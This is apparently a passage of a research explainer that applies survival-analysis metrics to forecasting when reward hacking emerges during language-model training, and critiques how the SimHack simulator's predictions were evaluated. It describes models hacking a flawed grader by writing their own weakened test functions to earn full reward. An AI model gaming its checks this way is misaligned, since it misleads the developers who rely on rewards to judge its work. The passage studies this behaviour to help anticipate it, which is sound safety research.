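Runs C and E are censored. Counting C as a negative puts the chance of emergence by step 200 at 3/5, or 60%, but the exploit might have emerged in C later. Leaving C out gives 3/4, or 75%, but ignores the 100 steps C completed without the exploit emerging. The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses each run for as long as it lasted. At each step where the exploit emerges, it takes the fraction of runs still under observation that get past that step: 4/5 at step 50, 3/4 at step 80 and 1/2 at step 140, when only D and E remain. Multiplying these fractions gives a 30% chance of no emergence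 by step 200, so the estimated chance of emergence is 70%.

This assumes that C was as likely to develop the exploit later as the runs that continued. That is reasonable if C ended because a machine failed, but not if a developer stopped it because its reward was rising suspiciously. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the second case dependent censoring and warn that it biases all the common versions of the concordance index.

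### The concordance index

The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of runs in which the run with the earlier emergence also has the earlier prediction. A pair is comparable if we know which run showed emergence first, and tied predictions count as half. The index is usually traced to Harrell, Califf and colleagues (1982), in *Evaluating the yield of medical tests*. *Overall C as a measure of discrimination in survival analysis* (2004) describes it as a natural extension of the area under the ROC curve.

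Eight of the ten pairs in our example are comparable. We cannot compare C with D or E because C stopped before emergence occurred in either of them. Emergence occurred first in run A, which also has the earliest prediction, so its four pairs are in the right order. Run B should have an earlier prediction than C, D and E, but its prediction is earlier only than E's, so one of those three pairs is in the right order. The pair D and E is also in the right order. The index is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. If we used yes-or-no labels at step 200 and left C out, the AUC would be 1, but it would be based on only three pairs.

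The comparable pairs may not represent all pairs. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* points out that the index often leaves out pairs of low-risk cases because neither case has an event. A common correction gives more weight to events that occur when few cases remain under observation.

Doubling every predicted time leaves the concordance index unchanged, as Lillelund and colleagues note, so the index does not measure whether the predicted times are right. They reviewed 92 papers on survival analysis and found that about 72% used metrics that did not match their stated objectives. The index is also not a proper score, which means that a false forecast can score better on average than the true distribution. In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) constructed a false forecast that scored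 0.749 on a version of the index for whole distributions, while the true distribution scored 0.541.

### ROC curves for a chosen step

Heagerty, Lumley and Pepe (2000), in *Time-Dependent ROC Curves for Censored Survival Data and a Diagnostic Marker*, proposed drawing a separate ROC curve for each time of interest. At step t, the positives are the runs in which emergence has occurred, and the negatives are those in which it has not. A run can therefore be a negative at one step and a positive later. In our example, an earlier prediction counts as a higher score:

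| Step | Positives | Negatives | Unknown | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B, C, D, E | None | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| 100 | A, B | C, D, E | None | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 150 | A, B, D | E | C | 3/3 = 1.00 |

*Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research* (Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona, 2017) explains that leaving out C at step 150 can bias the result. Heagerty and colleagues' first method instead applies the Kaplan-Meier estimate to the cases above each threshold. Its estimated hit rate can fall when the threshold is lowered, although the true hit rate cannot. Their second method avoids this problem by also using cases with similar scores.

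A developer who plans to train for 100 steps needs to know which runs will develop an exploit by then. The AUC at step 100 suits this question better than the concordance index, which also depends on the order in which exploits emerge before the deadline. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, constructed an example in which every case has the same 63% chance of an event by the deadline. The AUC at the deadline is correctly 0.5, since no measurement can rank cases that have equal chances. But one measurement has a concordance index of 0.619 because it is related to the timing of the events. Blanche and colleagues also prove that ranking cases by their true chance of an event by the deadline gives the highest possible true AUC at that deadline.

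### Pinball loss for a predicted percentile

A developer may want to know how long a run can continue before hacking becomes likely. A forecast of the 20th percentile gives a step with a 20% chance of emergence before it and an 80% chance of emergence after it. The pinball loss scores such a forecast. If q is the predicted percentile at level α and emergence occurs at step y, the loss is

α × (y − q) if y is at least q,

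(1 − α) × (q − y) if y is less than q.

Under the pinball loss for the 20th percentile, a forecast that is ten steps too late loses 8 points, and one that is ten steps too early loses 2. The loss is proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the percentile they actually believe. Raising the forecast q by one step increases the loss by 0.8 if emergence comes before q and reduces it by 0.2 if emergence comes after, so the expected loss is lowest when the chance of emergence before q is 20%. For the 50th percentile, the loss is half the absolute error.

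For censored runs, *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) caps both the forecast and the outcome at the end of the run. If the forecaster's 20th percentile for run C is step 70, the loss is 0.2 × (100 − 70), or 6. If it is step 150, it is capped at step 100 and the loss is zero, because the run is consistent with the forecast. This method requires knowing when each run would have ended without emergence. When that is unknown, as it often is for patients, Jonkers and colleagues average over the possible end times, but training runs usually have a planned length.

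### A score for the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers all percentiles at once. Let F(s) be the forecast chance that emergence has occurred by step s. At every step, we take the squared difference between F(s) and the truth, which is 0 before emergence and 1 afterwards, and add up these squares:

CRPS = ∫ from 0 to y of F(s)² ds + ∫ from y to c of (1 − F(s))² ds,

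where c is the planned end of the run. For a censored run, we use only the first integral and stop at c. The CRPS is therefore the Brier score added up over every possible deadline. It is measured in steps, and for a forecast of a single step within the run it equals the absolute error.

Suppose each forecast in our example spreads its probability evenly over the 100 steps centred on the predicted median. For run B, the range is 70 to 170 and emergence occurred at step 80. The first integral is 10³/(3 × 100²), or 0.03, and the second is 90³/(3 × 100²), or 24.3. The results for all five runs, in steps, are:

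| Run | Predicted 20th percentile | Pinball loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| B | 90 | 8.0 | 24.3 |
| C | 70 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| D | 60 | 16.0 | 33.3 |
| E | 150 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| Average | | 8.8 | 16.5 |

If we doubled every step in the forecasts, the concordance index would still be 0.75, but the average CRPS would rise to 33.1.

The CRPS is strictly proper when every emergence time is known. With censored runs, it remains proper only if we also cut the forecast off at the end of the run. An earlier version, the survival-CRPS, let the second integral continue past that point. Rindt and colleagues showed that if all runs end at the same step, forecasters score best by stating that emergence is certain by that step, whatever the true chance. Probability placed beyond the end worsens the score when emergence occurs during the run, but does not improve it enough to compensate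 when emergence does not occur. In their test, a false forecast had a survival-CRPS of 1.646, better than the 3.884 of the true distribution.

Rindt and colleagues proved that the logarithmic score does work when censoring is independent. If emergence occurs, the score is minus the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the step where it occurs. For a censored run, the score is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability that the run would reach its last step without emergence. For run C that probability was 50%, so the score is 0.69.

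### How SimHack predicts onset

Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that predicts a distribution of onset steps before a training run begins. Most of their 325 runs used programming problems whose instructions mention a test function but do not show it. The model can write its own version, and the flawed scoring procedure gives full reward if that version accepts the answer. An answer with weakened tests counts as a hack even if its program is correct. Onset is again the point at which at least half of the answers are hacks.

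The simulator does not contain a language model. For each problem, it stores the chances that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it:

1. selects the problems that the recipe would use at that step;
2. draws simulated answers from the stored chances;
3. updates the chances for all problems, because a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others.

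The update multiplies the existing tendencies by one set of numbers and adds another. Both sets depend on the simulated answers. Deng and colleagues fitted this rule to the answers recorded at each step of real runs. To predict a new recipe, they measure the starting chances on the untrained model and run the simulation 100 times to get 100 onset steps.

The main test fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe, then predicted runs of the 4-billion-parameter model under eight unseen recipes. These recipes differed in problem order, learning rate or number of answers per problem, and each had ten real runs. The comparison method used five of these runs to predict the other five, averaged over 100 random splits.

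| Predictor | Relative error of the median | Pinball loss, 20th percentile | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.0786 | 0.852 |
| Five real runs of the recipe | 23.5% | 0.0828 | 0.667 |

SimHack also used much less computation. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while five runs of each of the eight recipes, at about 49 GPU-hours per run, would take about 1,960.

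### How strong the results are

The evidence is strongest for the median. SimHack's error was lower than that of the real runs on six of the eight recipes, higher on one, and tied on one. Its average advantage was 12.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6 if the recipes are treated as independent. A median of five runs varies considerably by chance, much more than a median of 100 simulations.

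Relative error also favours low predictions, which could help or hurt either method. Suppose the observed median is equally likely to be step 100 or step 200. Always predicting 100 and always predicting 150 both give an average error of 50 steps, but the average relative error is 25% for predicting 100 and 37.5% for predicting 150. In an extreme case simulated in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), a forecaster who always predicted a value near zero had a relative error about 18 times smaller than one who knew the true mean each day.

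SimHack's advantage over the five real runs in pinball loss is only 0.004, with a standard error of 0.024. It did better on four recipes and worse on three. Without the recipe that puts the problems most prone to hacking last, the five real runs would have the lower average loss, 0.055 against 0.069.

The usual pinball loss compares the prediction with each run. Deng and colleagues instead compare the predicted 20th percentile with the observed one and divide the result by the observed value. A loss of 0.0786 could mean the prediction was 10% too late or 39% too early. The proof that the pinball loss is proper does not cover this version.

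Each rank correlation is computed from only eight recipes. After a Fisher transformation, its standard error is 1/√(8 − 3), or about 0.45, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.97 for SimHack and −0.07 to 0.93 for the five real runs. SimHack's ranking is probably better than chance, but eight recipes are too few to show that it is better than the ranking from real runs. In a separate test on eight problem orders, four of them chosen because their predicted onset was late, the correlation was 0.79, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.96.

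### Runs that never reached onset

Deng and colleagues assigned the final training step as the onset of any run that never reached the 50% threshold. Both predictors have an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which used less than half the usual learning rate, probably because none of its ten real runs reached the threshold, so all were assigned the final step.

The assignment affects the three metrics differently:

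- **Median error:** The median changes only if about half the runs or more are censored. It then equals the final step, however much later onset would have been.
- **Pinball loss:** The 20th percentile changes only if roughly 80% or more of the runs are censored, so this metric is less sensitive.
- **Rank correlation:** A recipe whose median is the final step goes last. If several recipes have such a median, they tie, even if their true onsets are far apart.

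Without the zero-error recipe, the average median error rises from 11.3% to 12.9% for SimHack and from 23.5% to 26.9% for the real runs. If that recipe came last in every ranking, removing it lowers the rank correlation to about 0.78 for SimHack, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.97, and to about 0.50 for the real runs. Predicting that a much lower learning rate delays hacking is useful, but probably easier than ranking the other recipes.

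Assigning the final step can be valid. SimHack's simulations also stop at the final step, so the forecast and the outcome are cut off at the same point, as Jonkers and colleagues recommend. The results are then valid for onset within the planned run, but not within a longer one. Cutting off only the outcome would be a mistake, because a forecast of step 400 for a run that ended at step 200 without onset would count as 200 steps wrong, although it may have been exactly right.

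The larger problem is that the median discards most of the forecast. If no real run of a recipe reaches onset, a simulator has a median error of zero whether 55% or 99% of its simulations end without onset. The logarithmic score for each real run would be 0.60 at 55% and 0.01 at 99%. The CRPS, cut off at the end of each run, would also be lower at 99%. Either score would use every real run separately and would still work if the runs had different lengths.

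Censoring also affects SimHack's most practical result, the 96.6% delay in hacking under the problem orders it selected. If any of those orders had a median onset equal to the final step, the true delay could be longer.
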